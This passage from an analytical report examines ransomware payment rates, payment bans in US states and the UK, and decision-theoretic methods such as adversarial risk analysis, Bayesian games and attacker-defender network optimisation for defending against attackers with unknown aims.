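Concern for their reputation has also failed to make attackers keep their promises. A victim who buys a decryption key quickly learns whether it works, but nobody can check whether a gang has deleted stolen data, and keeping a copy is less trouble for the gang. When police seized the systems of LockBit, a gang with about 7,000 victims, in 2024, they found that it had not deliberately deleted any stolen data since 2022. Many advisers had assumed it would, because its future income depended on being trusted. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes the case of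 the software company Klue, whose customer records a group called Icarus stole in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid for the data to be deleted, but a separate criminal group was later found to have samples of it.

### How many victims pay

Coveware's figures go back to 2019. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, gives its own estimates, some of which appear in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*.

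| Year | Victims who paid, Coveware's cases | Victims who paid, Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% | |
| 2020 | 70% | |
| 2021 | 49% | |
| 2022 | 41% | 79% |
| 2023 | 37% | |
| 2024 | 30% | 63% |
| 2025 | 24% | 28% |

Both series fall, but for 2024 they differ by more than 30 points. The steep drop in the Chainalysis series from 2024 to 2025 is probably due in part to how the company counts victims. Coveware's figures cover only victims who hired it. Veeam's review for the second quarter of 2026, also called *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), states that its cases are not a representative sample of the market. It reports a payment rate of 19% for that quarter, the lowest on record, and 15% for victims whose data was only copied. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise in the third quarter, with nearly 80%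 of victims still not paying.

GuidePoint's payment rate fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year. The lower rate is about six of the 29 victims for whom it negotiated in the third quarter of 2026. GuidePoint notes that its cases tend to be severe.

Attacks became more common in 2025, which suggests that refusals to pay did not deter gangs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives figures that imply the average income from an attack fell by about 39%. Check Point counted 2,830 names on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. Part of that growth may not reflect more attacks, because the sites mainly list victims who have not paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse. But on Coveware's payment rates, this would have added only about 9% to the lists between 2024 and 2025.

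A better explanation is that attacks remain profitable when 20% of victims pay. The average payment in Coveware's cases was about $1,025,000 in the third quarter, or roughly $205,000 per victim once those who refused are included. The equivalent figure for GuidePoint's cases is about $66,000. These averages leave out failed intrusions, and a few very large payments raise them. Even so, a gang that spends a few thousand dollars on an attack has no reason to stop.

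Payment rates have fallen furthest for data theft. In several campaigns, the gang CL0P has used a flaw in a widely used product to steal data from many organisations at once. Veeam reports that nearly 20% of victims paid in CL0P's first campaign of 2023, about 2.5% in the next, and none in a campaign that began in 2024. The gang still ran another campaign in 2025. Coveware expects some gangs to respond to these refusals by returning to simpler attacks with more predictable results, such as encryption.

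### Bans in North Carolina and Florida

A government can try to commit victims in advance to refusing a ransom by making payment illegal. CPO Magazine's *UK Preparing Ban on Ransomware Payments for Public Sector and Critical Infrastructure* notes that many countries restrict payments by government agencies, but few extend the restriction to local government or the wider public sector. Two American states did so early. In 2021, North Carolina barred state agencies and local governments from paying or communicating with the attacker. Florida passed a ban covering state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022. North Carolina's wording describes attackers who encrypt data and offer to unlock it, while Florida's also covers demands for money to keep data private.

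The bans did not end attacks on public bodies. In 2024 the gang RansomHub stole data from Florida's Department of Health and published it. One case does not show whether attacks became rarer, however, and that is hard to measure. The obvious study would compare public bodies in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the bans, but each state has so few attacks on public bodies in a year that chance would have a large effect on the result. Many victims also never report an attack.

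Counting names on leak sites instead would make a ban look worse than it is. Suppose half the public bodies that gangs attacked used to pay and so stayed off the lists. If a ban stopped all payments without changing the number of attacks, the number of names would double.

### The British plan

The United Kingdom is preparing a broader ban. Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (2026) describes the original plan, which had three parts: a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, a system for preventing payments by others, and compulsory reporting of attacks. Under the second part, victims outside the ban would have had to tell officials before paying, and officials could have blocked payments that broke sanctions.

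On 3 December 2026 the government confirmed the ban and relaxed its other proposals. The ban will cover hospitals, schools, councils and infrastructure operators (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). It is not yet law, but the government intends to put it into the National Security Bill. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days. According to Martin's *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026), the announcement did not mention the system for preventing payments, and victims will have to disclose a payment only after making it.

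The government will tell infrastructure operators whether the ban covers them, but it won't publish a list. Martin asked how the ban could deter attackers who don't know which victims it covers, and received no answer. The problem is serious for private operators, but less so for hospitals and councils, which anyone can recognise. Suppose an extortionist faces a group of similar firms without backups, and the ban covers half of them. He expects half his successful attacks to bring in a ransom, so an attack earns him 0.5 × 48 − 10 = 14 and he attacks them all. The covered firms lose 80 each on average instead of 56. The ban would have to cover at least 79% of the group to deter him.

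Publishing the list would solve this problem but also show attackers whom to attack instead. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom* warns that private companies outside the ban may become more of a target. Martin cites experts who doubt that gangs choose their victims so carefully, since most ransomware attacks are opportunistic. If they are right, the ban will divert fewer attacks to other firms but also deter fewer attacks on the organisations it covers.

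### Who gains and who loses from a ban

A legal ban on ransom payments can make all firms refuse to pay at once, which separate promises cannot do. Suppose 100 firms have no backups and an attacker can't tell them apart. If they all pay, each loses 56 on average. If one commits to refusing, the attacker still attacks them all, and that firm loses 80. So no firm wants to be the first to refuse, although all of them would lose nothing if the attacker knew that none would pay. The Cabinet Office makes a simpler version of this argument, that criminals will not attempt attacks that bring them no money.

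A ban on ransom payments would mainly harm victims who can't recover without paying, since those with working backups mostly refuse to pay already. Veeam traces two-thirds of decisions to pay to missing or failed backups. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* warns that a ban could disrupt essential services for longer, and says the assumption that it would deter attackers is untested. Veeam also cites research that found death rates in hospitals were 35% to 41% higher during ransomware attacks.

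That figure doesn't show how many lives a ransom would save, because it doesn't compare hospitals that paid with hospitals that refused. Paying often achieves less than victims hope. Coveware's clients need eight days on average to recover with a decryption key, and in a survey by Veeam only 10% of organisations that paid got back more than 90% of their data. If the firm in the ransomware example has no backups and the key fails, it loses 70 by paying and another 100 by restoring. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if the key works more than 70% of the time. Below that, the firm should refuse even if paying is legal.

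Some victims will break the law and pay in secret unless the expected penalty is high enough. For the firm hit by ransomware, it has to exceed 30, so if the authorities discover one secret payment in five, the fine has to exceed 150. A hospital that would lose 400 by refusing to pay would need an expected penalty above 330, but no government will want to fine a hospital that paid to reopen its wards. The state then has the same time-inconsistency problem that it tried to remove for the victim.

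The gang can also threaten to reveal a secret payment. Leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group, a gang that steals data from law firms, identified several victims that had paid to keep their cases quiet.

A ban also deters attackers less when they have other income. In the version of the example where the attacker sells stolen data for 20, he expects to earn 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 from an unprotected firm that never pays, so he still attacks. That firm loses 96 on average, compared with 72 if it could pay. If the firm also hardens its systems, the attacker expects to lose 5 and stays away, and the firm's total cost is 20.

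A ban that works can also weaken the reasons for keeping backups. A public body that must refuse to pay, and expects an attack with probability 0.2, spends 23 on average with backups and 16 without. It would save money by dropping them, but would then have no good way to recover from an attack. A government that forbids payment therefore also has to require tested backups or pay for them. The British plan includes £90 million of support for small and medium-sized businesses, but the ban does not cover most of them.

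## What can a defender do without knowing the attacker's aims?

Visible backups and a believable refusal to pay deter an attacker who wants a ransom but not one who wants to do damage. A firm usually can't tell in advance which kind it will face.

Suppose the attacker in the ransomware example may be a saboteur instead of an extortionist. The saboteur gains 50 (in thousands of euros) from any successful intrusion, whatever the firm does afterwards, and an attack costs him 10. He attacks regardless of the firm's opening move, because even against hardened systems he expects to earn 0.25 × 50 − 10 = 2.5. He has no key to sell, so the firm has to restore its systems after every successful intrusion.

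| Opening move | Expected cost if he is an extortionist | If he is a saboteur | If there is a 20% chance that he is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 56 | 80 | 60.8 |
| Harden the systems | 37.5 | 45 | 39 |
| Keep offline backups | 15 | 55 | 23 |
| Do both | 35 | 47.5 | 37.5 |

If t is the chance that the attacker is a saboteur, backups cost 15 + 40t on average and hardening costs 37.5 + 7.5t. Backups are cheaper when t is below 9/13, or about 0.69, and hardening is cheaper above that. Doing both is never the cheapest option. The firm therefore only has to judge whether saboteurs make up more than about two-thirds of its likely attackers, not estimate t precisely. Most firms could rule that out, though a firm that supplies an army at war might not be able to.

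This calculation still assumes that the firm knows everything about each kind of attacker, including what he expects it to do after an attack.

### Forecasting the attacker's choice

David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis in 2009 for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aims. She estimates the probability of each attack by solving the attacker's problem many times with different guesses about him. Rios and Rios Insua set out the following steps for the three-move game.

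1. The defender finds her best recovery action for each opening move d1 and attack result s. This step is the same as under common knowledge, because it depends only on her own utility.
2. She describes her uncertainty about the attacker with probability distributions over three things: his utility uA(a, s, d2), his estimate pA(s | d1, a) of how well each attack would work, and his forecast pA(d2 | d1, a, s) of her recovery action.
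3. She draws one value of each at random, which gives her one fully described attacker, and calculates his expected utility from each attack:

   ψA(d1, a) = the sum over s of pA(s | d1, a) × [the sum over d2 of pA(d2 | d1, a, s) × uA(a, s, d2)].

   She notes which attack is best for him against each opening move.
4. She repeats this n times and counts:

   pD(a | d1) = (number of draws in which a is his best attack against d1) / n.

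5. She chooses the d1 that maximises the sum over a of pD(a | d1) × ψD(d1, a), where ψD is her own expected utility.

In the ransomware example, suppose the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the attacker is a saboteur. If he is an extortionist, the firm doesn't know how likely he thinks a firm is to pay. It believes his estimate is between 50% and 100% for a firm without backups and between 0% and 30% for a firm with backups, with all values in each range equally likely.

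One draw might produce an extortionist who thinks that a firm with backups pays 25% of the time. He expects to earn 0.8 × 0.25 × 60 − 10 = 2, so he attacks. An extortionist who puts the chance at 10% expects to lose 5.2 and stays away. The example is simple enough to work out the exact proportions by hand.

| Opening move | Extortionists who attack | All attackers who attack | Firm's expected cost |
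|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% | 100% | 60.8 |
| Harden the systems | 67% | 73% | 34.3 |
| Keep offline backups | 31% | 44% | 32.8 |
| Do both | 0% | 20% | 37.5 |

Backups are still the best choice, but their advantage over hardening has fallen from 16 to less than 2. Some extortionists attack a firm with backups because they wrongly expect it to pay, while others leave a hardened firm alone because they doubt it will. If their estimates of the chance that a firm with backups will pay ranged up to 35% instead of 30%, hardening would be the better choice. No firm knows extortionists' beliefs that precisely, so on these assumptions the two options are about equally good.

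In the same calculation, if evidence of working backups convinced every extortionist that the firm's chance of paying was below 20%, none of them would attack it and its expected cost would drop to 23.

### Choosing the distributions

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues advise a defender who thinks the attacker has information similar to hers to start from her own estimates and add some uncertainty. In their small example, they break down the likelihood of an attack into two quantities that are easier to estimate, the chance of success the attacker would need before attacking and the chance he thinks he has. They assume that the chance he needs averages one-third, and that the chance he thinks he has lies between 50% and 100% if the target is undefended and between 10% and 40% if it is defended.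 Attacking is then his best choice in 92% of random draws without a defence and in 43% with one.

They argue that this approach also gives more precise forecasts than asking an expert for the probability directly, since the variance of the results is about 2,500 times smaller. Their comparison doesn't support this, because the variance they report for their own method is the random error of a simulation with 10,000 draws, which would be equally small if the distributions were badly wrong. The variance for direct judgement reflects how widely an expert's answers might range. A better argument for breaking up the question is that the expert has to state assumptions that other people can check.

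### Beliefs about beliefs

The defender's hardest estimate is the attacker's forecast of her recovery. If he makes that forecast by reasoning from her point of view, she has to consider what he thinks she will do, which may depend on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Assuming common knowledge ends this regress. Rios and Rios Insua have the defender continue this reasoning for as long as she has information to add. At the next level she uses a noninformative distribution, which favours no possibility over another, then checks whether changing it would change her decision.

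The regress, in which each side tries to predict the other's predictions, can be short in a three-move game. The defender moves last, so she doesn't have to predict the attacker when she chooses her recovery. To predict that choice, the attacker only needs to know what each recovery action would cost her. If he doesn't know those costs and tries to infer them from her opening move, the regress returns, because she chose that move with his reaction in mind.

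Guessing what the attacker believes about the defender is harder to avoid when the players move simultaneously. In Rios and Rios Insua's example of undercover air marshals, the defender thinks there is an 80% chance that she faces a group capable of analysing her decision and a 20% chance that she faces a less capable one. To predict what the capable group will do, she models how it sees her choice, which requires her to estimate what it thinks she expects it to do. She has no information about that, so she treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. From this she estimates that the capable group will attempt a hijacking with probability 0.84 and the other group with probability 0.39, which gives an overall probability of 0.75. Her expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

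The arbitrary assumption at the deepest level has little effect here. Marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above 0.31, and halving the estimate for the capable group would raise that threshold only to about 0.41.

Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025), in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, stop the regress at a fixed level. Their defender plans against an attacker who maximises his own expected utility but does not think of her as a strategist. In the ransomware example, an extortionist who treats the recovery as a chance event doesn't deduce that a firm with backups would refuse to pay, so the analyst has to build that into the extortionist's forecast.

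### The Somali piracy case

The most complete three-move application is the Somali piracy case in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, discussed earlier. The shipowner estimates the pirates' payoffs, in millions of euros, as 2.27 if she pays the ransom, 0.97 if she abandons the ship, −1.28 if the navy intervenes and −0.53 if the attack fails. She doesn't know the pirates' appetite for risk, so she draws it from a wide range. She models their chances of success with distributions centred on her own estimates.

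The pirates can also attack one of three similar ships, about which the defender assumes almost nothing. She solves the pirates' decision problem 1,000 times and counts how often her ship is their best target. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives her average total cost, including a monetary value for any deaths among the guards.

| Opening move | Chance that they attack her ship | Chance that an attack succeeds | Cost of the move (thousands of euros) | Average total cost (thousands of euros) |
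|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.3% | 40% | 0 | 178 |
| One armed guard | 1.8% | 10% | 50 | 58 |
| Two armed guards | 0.02% | 5% | 150 | 150 |
| Sail round Africa | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The owner's best plan is to hire one guard and pay the ransom if pirates take the ship. The paper repeats the calculation for three attitudes to risk, and only the most cautious owner sails round Africa. That owner spends 442,000 euros more on average to avoid about a 0.2% chance of losing more than 4 million euros.

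The result depends more on the 19% chance of attack than on her attitude to risk. A journalist's estimate from past attacks put the chance at 0.5%. At that rate, an unprotected voyage would cost only about 4,600 euros on average, and the guard would not be worth hiring. The paper rejects the historical figure because pirates prefer some ships to others. But its own figure depends heavily on the assumption that only four comparable ships are in the area, and it notes that the probability would fall if there were more. The guard is worth hiring if an unprotected ship has more than about a 6% chance of attack, so an owner should first find out how many similar ships the pirates could choose from.

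### A competitor who floods a website

Rios Insua and colleagues applied the method to the firm whose competitor may flood its website with traffic, a case with only two moves. The firm can buy a fire-protection system, a firewall, a set of security procedures, and one of four sizes of a service that absorbs hostile traffic. These choices give 40 possible portfolios, which the firm can combine with insurance.

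The competitor chooses how many times to attack, up to 30, and gains whatever market share the firm loses. Each attempt costs him 792 euros and carries a 0.2% risk of detection, which would cost him about 2.4 million euros. The firm is unsure about his chances, his costs and his attitude to risk, so it solves his decision problem 20,000 times for each level of protection.

| Capacity of the protection service (gigabits per second) | Price (euros) | Chance of any attack | Chance of 25 or more attempts |
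|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 2,400 | 100% | 92% |
| 5 | 3,600 | 100% | 76% |
| 10 | 4,800 | 100% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 0% | 0% |

The firm's best portfolio consists of the largest service, a firewall, the fire-protection system and comprehensive insurance. With the 8,000-euro budget, its best portfolio costs 7,650 euros and includes the 10-gigabit service instead of the largest one. The firm no longer deters the competitor and expects about 21 attempts, although only about 3% of them would overwhelm the service.

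The firm estimates that one attempt against the 10-gigabit service would bring the attacker about 1,200 euros on average, while the attempt and the risk of detection would cost him about 5,700. He attacks only because the model assumes that he likes risk very much. If he cared only about his average profit, the 10-gigabit service would deter him and save the firm 7,200 euros.

The result also depends on which services are available. In a simplified version of the case, Ekin and colleagues let the firm choose its capacity in steps of 5 gigabits, and 15 gigabits is enough to deter the competitor. The firm in the original case may need the 1,000-gigabit service only because nothing between 10 and 1,000 gigabits is available.

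### When the two methods disagree

In an appendix, Rios Insua and colleagues compare their method with game theory. In their example, an organisation has to connect two data centres on a campus it shares with others. It can use the campus network unprotected for free, use it with encryption and other protection for 25,000 euros, or install a dedicated line for 100,000 euros. An insider may try to steal data, and losing all of it would cost the organisation 300,000 euros.

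In the game-theoretic version, the organisation knows that an attack costs the insider 12,000 and that all the data is worth 33,000 to him. He expects to get about 26% of it, worth 8,700, from the protected network, so he stays away. He would attack the unprotected network, where he expects to get about 62%. The organisation therefore chooses the protected network.

In the other version, the organisation knows only ranges for the attacker's costs, gains and attitude to risk. It estimates the chance of an attack at 18% on the protected network, 57% on the unprotected one and zero on the dedicated line, and it chooses the dedicated line.

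The paper seems to have swapped two of its game-theoretic utilities. It gives −1.117 for the protected network, −19.086 for the unprotected network and −2,960.141 for the dedicated line, but its formulas give −19.086 for the dedicated line. The protected network is still the best choice.

The disagreement depends on the organisation's aversion to risk as well as its uncertainty about the insider. In this example, the organisation is so averse to risk that it prefers the dedicated line once the chance of an attack on the protected network exceeds about 3%. If it cared only about average cost, both methods would lead to the same choice, because the protected network would cost an average of 25,000 + 0.18 × 90,000 = 41,200, well below the dedicated line's 100,000.

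Uncertainty matters more in Ekin and colleagues' example of a company that chooses among ten levels of protection. If the company knows the attacker's attitude to risk, its best choice is level 8, which only just deters him. If it is unsure of his attitude, its best choice is level 9. An attacker who shared the company's estimate of his chances would attack in about 42% of draws at level 8 and in none at level 9. Level 9 costs 50,000 euros more than level 8 and prevents an average loss of about 147,000 euros, so a company with no aversion to risk would also choose it.

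Ekin and colleagues also re-solved the original game 10,000 times with slightly different assumptions about the attacker. Level 8 was best in only 25% of cases, and level 9 was best in 42%. They suggest first solving the game as if the attacker's aims were known, and keeping the answer if it still holds under such changes. Otherwise, they suggest that the analyst switch to adversarial risk analysis and test that answer the same way. This order seems sensible because the cheapest protection that deters a known attacker will often be barely enough, so it may fail if the assumptions are slightly wrong.

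### Bayesian equilibrium

In 1967, John Harsanyi developed a way to handle unknown aims in game theory. Each player has a type, known only to that player, that determines their utilities and beliefs. The probabilities of the types are common knowledge, an assumption called the common prior. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player makes a best reply to the other players' strategies.

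The first table in this section gives the Bayesian solution for a firm that faces an extortionist or a saboteur. Each type of attacker knows his own aims and sees the opening move, so he doesn't need to know the probability the firm assigns to each type. Ekin and colleagues make a similar point about two-move games generally. In these games, the defender's distribution over possible attackers can serve as the common prior, and the two methods give the same answer, although they rest on different principles.

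When the defender moves again after the attack, adversarial risk analysis and Bayesian equilibrium can give different answers, because only the first lets the defender plan for an attacker who is wrong about that move. In the second calculation for the ransomware firm, some extortionists thought that a firm with backups would pay 25% of the time, when in fact it would never pay. In a Bayesian equilibrium, an extortionist could be unsure about a firm with backups only if some firms of that kind really did pay, and his estimate would have to match their share.

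Rios and Rios Insua consider the common prior unrealistic for security, since it would require opponents to reveal their beliefs about each other. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) adds the practical argument that an adviser to one player in a simultaneous game with n players has to estimate n − 1 probability distributions, while a Bayesian game needs n × (n − 1). With five players, that is 4 distributions instead of 20. This count leaves out the work of modelling each opponent's reasoning, which may take most of the effort.

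### Planning for the worst case

A defender can also choose a move without assigning probabilities to the attacker's aims. She lists the attackers she might face and picks a move that does acceptably against all of them. Three such rules give the following results for the ransomware firm. Regret is how much more a move costs than the best move against the same attacker.

| Opening move | Highest cost | Largest regret | Product of the two costs |
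|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 41 | 4,480 |
| Harden the systems | 45 | 22.5 | 1,688 |
| Keep offline backups | 55 | 10 | 825 |
| Do both | 47.5 | 20 | 1,663 |

To minimise its worst-case cost, the firm should harden its systems, but it will then pay 22.5 more than necessary if the attacker is an extortionist. Under the other two rules, it should choose backups.

Zhang and Malacaria (2025), in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, tested the regret and product rules on a different kind of uncertainty, about how well security controls work. Their attacker moves through a network step by step along the path where he is most likely to succeed, and their model has no recovery stage. They generated random networks, let the effectiveness of each control vary by up to 50% either way, and measured the average risk over 1,000 random cases. The product rule cut the average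 risk by 5.8% to 11.6% compared with using the middle estimate for every control, and the regret rule cut it by 5.7% to 9.9%.

Zhang and Malacaria's test favours the product rule because it scores average performance, while the regret rule guards against the worst case. The larger difficulty for a defender with unknown enemies is deciding which attackers to list. Every rule favours backups if the firm in the ransomware example leaves out the saboteur, but they may all favour something else if it adds an attacker who can destroy backups.

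### Attackers who make mistakes

The methods so far assume that the attacker always picks the action that he thinks is best. In a quantal response model, he picks better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes. If he expects to earn u from attacking and nothing from staying away, the usual formula is

chance that he attacks = 1 / (1 + e^(−λu)).

At λ = 0 he decides by tossing a coin, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the better action. For the firm facing an extortionist who knows how it will respond, the expected costs are:

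| λ | Chance that he attacks a firm with backups | Do nothing | Harden the systems | Keep offline backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28.0 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.05 | 38% | 48.7 | 29.8 | 30.1 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 54.8 | 30.9 | 25.8 |
| Very large | 0% | 56.0 | 37.5 | 15.0 |

Backups remain the best choice unless the attacker strikes non-paying firms more than about 37% of the time. An attacker who did that would lose money on a large share of its attacks, so ordinary mistakes by the attacker are unlikely to change the firm's decision.

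Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, study mistakes by the defender instead. She divides a budget between two sites, and the attacker then strikes the one where he expects to do more harm. They prove that she becomes no less likely to choose the best division as λ increases, and they leave the attacker's mistakes to later work. (Their formula for the attacker has a minus sign that would make him prefer the worse target, which is probably a misprint.)

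Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema proposed a related method for terrorism, in which the probability of each attack is proportional to its expected utility for the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would choose the best attack every time. In their method he does, and the probabilities come only from the defender's uncertainty about him. The distinction matters because better intelligence about an attacker would make his choice easier to predict if he always chooses the best attack, but not if he chooses at random.

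### Harsanyi's objection

Adversarial risk analysis applies an idea that Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey published in 1982. They argued that a player should assign probabilities to an opponent's actions, as she would to any other uncertain event, and choose her own action to maximize her expected utility. Harsanyi objected that this ignores valuable information, since the opponent is rational and expects her to be rational too. Kadane and Larkey replied that a player's beliefs about an opponent should depend on evidence about him, and that she may doubt that he is rational.

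Rios and Rios Insua say the main objection to the approach is that the probabilities of an attacker's actions are hard to assess. They respond by deriving those probabilities from a model of the attacker's decision. This also answers much of Harsanyi's complaint, because the model takes the attacker's rationality into account.

The defender still has to estimate the attacker's utilities and beliefs, and at some point she has to stop and guess. Harsanyi's method also depends on a guess, because someone has to supply the common prior, and it adds the assumption that the attacker agrees with it. For a defender who wants advice, an openly uncertain guess seems better than assuming that both sides share the same guess. Game theory keeps an advantage on other questions, such as what a government should expect if it changes the rules for thousands of firms and gangs. The attackers' beliefs will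 adapt to the new rules, so a distribution based on their present beliefs would soon be out of date.

### Simulating larger problems

The ransomware example needs only arithmetic, but the number of calculations grows quickly with the number of options. For each defence, the simplest simulation draws many possible attackers and estimates how much each attacker would value each attack by simulating the attack's outcome repeatedly. Ekin and colleagues' version of the flooding case has 40 levels of protection and 31 possible lengths of attack. With 1,000 simulated attackers per defence and 1,000 outcomes per estimate, this method would need about 1.2 billion samples.

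El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, looked for a simulation method that approximates the best decision when an exact solution is impractical. The method applies to any adversarial risk analysis model with a large but finite set of decisions. El-Amine makes continuous ranges finite by dividing them into steps.

Ekin and colleagues use augmented probability simulation instead, which avoids going through every option. The computer samples defences, attacks and outcomes together, with probability proportional to

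uD(d, s) × pD(s | d, a) × pD(a | d),

where d is the defence, a the attack and s its outcome. Each defence then appears in the sample in proportion to its expected utility, so the one that appears most often is the best. To produce the sample, the computer starts with any defence and proposes a change to it. It draws an attack by solving the problem of one random attacker, and then draws an outcome. If the new outcome has a higher utility than the current one, the computer accepts the change. If the new utility is, say, 80% of the current one, it accepts the change with probability 0.8. All utilities have to be positive for this to work.

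The method makes it hard to identify the best defence when several are almost equally good. Two defences with expected utilities of 0.95 and 0.90 would appear in 51% and 49% of the sample. Ekin and colleagues therefore raise the expected utilities to a power. With a power of 50, the shares would be about 94% and 6%.

They timed both methods on a two-move game in which each side chooses a number between 0 and 1.

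| Options for each side | Simple simulation | Augmented probability simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.007 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| 101 | 13.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

With steps of 0.001, the simple method didn't reach a stable answer to the defender's problem even with 10 million samples. Augmented simulation is therefore worth the effort only for large problems. Its running time rose tenfold when the number of options rose ninefold, although the formula for the number of samples doesn't include the number of options. Higher precision requires a longer run.

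Camacho and colleagues extend this technique from two-move games to any security game that an influence diagram for one defender and one attacker can represent. This includes games with continuous options and games with several stages, such as defence, attack and recovery. They describe this as the first general answer to Ross Shachter's 1986 question of how to solve influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker, and they demonstrate it on a disinformation campaign. The computation alternates between simulating the attacker's choices and optimising the defender's. It makes larger games solvable, but the analyst still has to supply every distribution that describes the attacker, and larger games need more of them.

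## How is the game solved for a large network?

Analysts who study power grids or hospital networks usually assume that the attacker wants to do as much damage as his resources allow, so they do not need probability distributions to describe him. The game is then zero-sum, and both players care about a single number, the defender's loss.

### Three nested problems

Brown and colleagues write the game as

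min over w in W of [ max over x in X(w) of ( min over y in Y(x) of c × y ) ].

Here w is the defence, x is the attack, and y is how the defender runs or repairs what is left, at a cost of c per unit of activity. W is the set of defences the defender can afford, X(w) is the set of attacks that the attacker has the resources for and that the defence still allows, and Y(x) is the set of activities that remain possible after the attack.

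The innermost problem finds the defender's cheapest response to a given attack. The middle problem finds the attack that makes that response most expensive, and the outer problem finds the defence that keeps this worst-case cost as low as possible. This is backward induction again, but with one objective instead of two.

Suppose a firm has three servers, A, B and C, and losing them would cost it 10, 8 and 5 respectively. It can make one server immune to attack. The attacker then attacks two servers, and afterwards the firm can restore only A.

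| Protected server | Servers lost to the attack | Loss if the firm ignores recovery | Loss after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 13 | 13 |
| B | A and C | 15 | 5 |
| C | A and B | 18 | 8 |

In the full model, the firm does best to protect server B, because it can restore A, the most valuable server, anyway. If it used a model without recovery, it would protect A and lose 13 instead of 5.

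This example has only nine combinations of defence and attack. A firm with 100 servers that can protect 10 and expects attacks on 5 has about 17 trillion possible defences, each with about 75 million possible attacks, so checking every combination works only for small problems. *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) uses the seven bridges around San Francisco Bay as an example. If the defender can protect three and the attacker can strike two, there are 35 × 21 = 735 cases, and an analyst can run a traffic model for each.

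Trying attacks at random is a poor substitute for optimisation. Alderson and colleagues drew 10,000 random attacks of each size on a model of the 1955 Soviet railway network, and even the most damaging of them did far less harm than the worst attack that optimisation found.

### Building a list of attacks

The usual method avoids checking most of the combinations by building up a short list of attacks. It alternates between two smaller problems. The master problem finds the best defence against the attacks on the list. The subproblem then finds the worst attack on that defence and adds it to the list.

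For the three servers, the list starts empty, so any defence looks perfect. Suppose the computer picks A.

| Round | Attacks on the list | Defence from the master problem | Lower bound on the loss | Worst attack on that defence | Loss from that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | 0 | B and C | 13 |
| 2 | B and C | B | 5 | A and C | 5 |

In round 2, the master problem compares the three defences against an attack on B and C. The loss is 13 if the firm protects A, 5 if it protects B and 8 if it protects C, so the master problem selects B.

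The master problem gives a lower bound on the firm's loss because it considers only some of the attacks, and having fewer options cannot help the attacker. The subproblem gives an upper bound because the firm can limit its loss to that amount by adopting the defence being tested. In round 2 both bounds are 5, so no other defence can be better, and the search stops without having considered an attack on A and B.

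Starting with the best defence doesn't always save time, because the computer may need to find more attacks to prove that it is the best. If the computer starts by protecting B and finds that the worst attack is on A and C, the master problem then gives a loss of zero for protecting C, because the firm would restore A. The bounds meet only in round 3, after the subproblem finds that an attack on A and B would cause a loss of 8 with C protected.

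The search always ends if the number of defences is finite. When the master problem selects a defence a second time, the worst attack on it is already on the list, so the bounds must meet. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) uses this argument for a defender who divides the network behind electric-car chargers into segments to limit how many power lines an intruder can overload. The search may still take many rounds on a big grid, but the two bounds are valid at any time, so the defender can stop early and know how far her plan could be from the best one.

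### Turning the attacker's problem into one problem

The subproblem is still hard to solve directly because it contains a minimisation inside a maximisation. Duality removes the inner problem when the recovery is a linear program, meaning that costs and limits are proportional to quantities that can vary continuously. Every linear program that minimises a cost has a dual, which is a linear program that maximises another quantity, and the two have the same best value when a best solution exists.

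Suppose the attacker has taken down server A, and a repair team has 4 hours. Each hour recovers 2 of the 10 that A is worth, so the firm minimises its loss, 10 − 2h, where h is the number of hours worked. It uses all 4 hours and loses 2. The dual of this problem assigns a value p to each hour of repair time. It maximises 10 − 4p, where p must be at least 2, the amount an hour recovers. The best p is 2, which gives the same loss of 2. Once the dual replaces the firm's problem, the attacker's choice and p are both chosen to maximise the loss, so a standard solver can find them together.

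If the attacker can also take away half of the team's time, the 4 becomes 4 − 2x, where x is 1 if he does so and 0 if not. The dual then contains the product of x and p, which makes it harder to solve. Brown and colleagues recommend keeping the last two hours available but subtracting a penalty of, say, 3 for each one used if he has attacked the team. The firm would never use an hour that recovers 2 and incurs a penalty of 3, so the effect is the same, and the dual no longer contains the product. Alderson and colleagues do this in the railway model by subtracting two tons from the total for every ton that crosses a damaged section of track.

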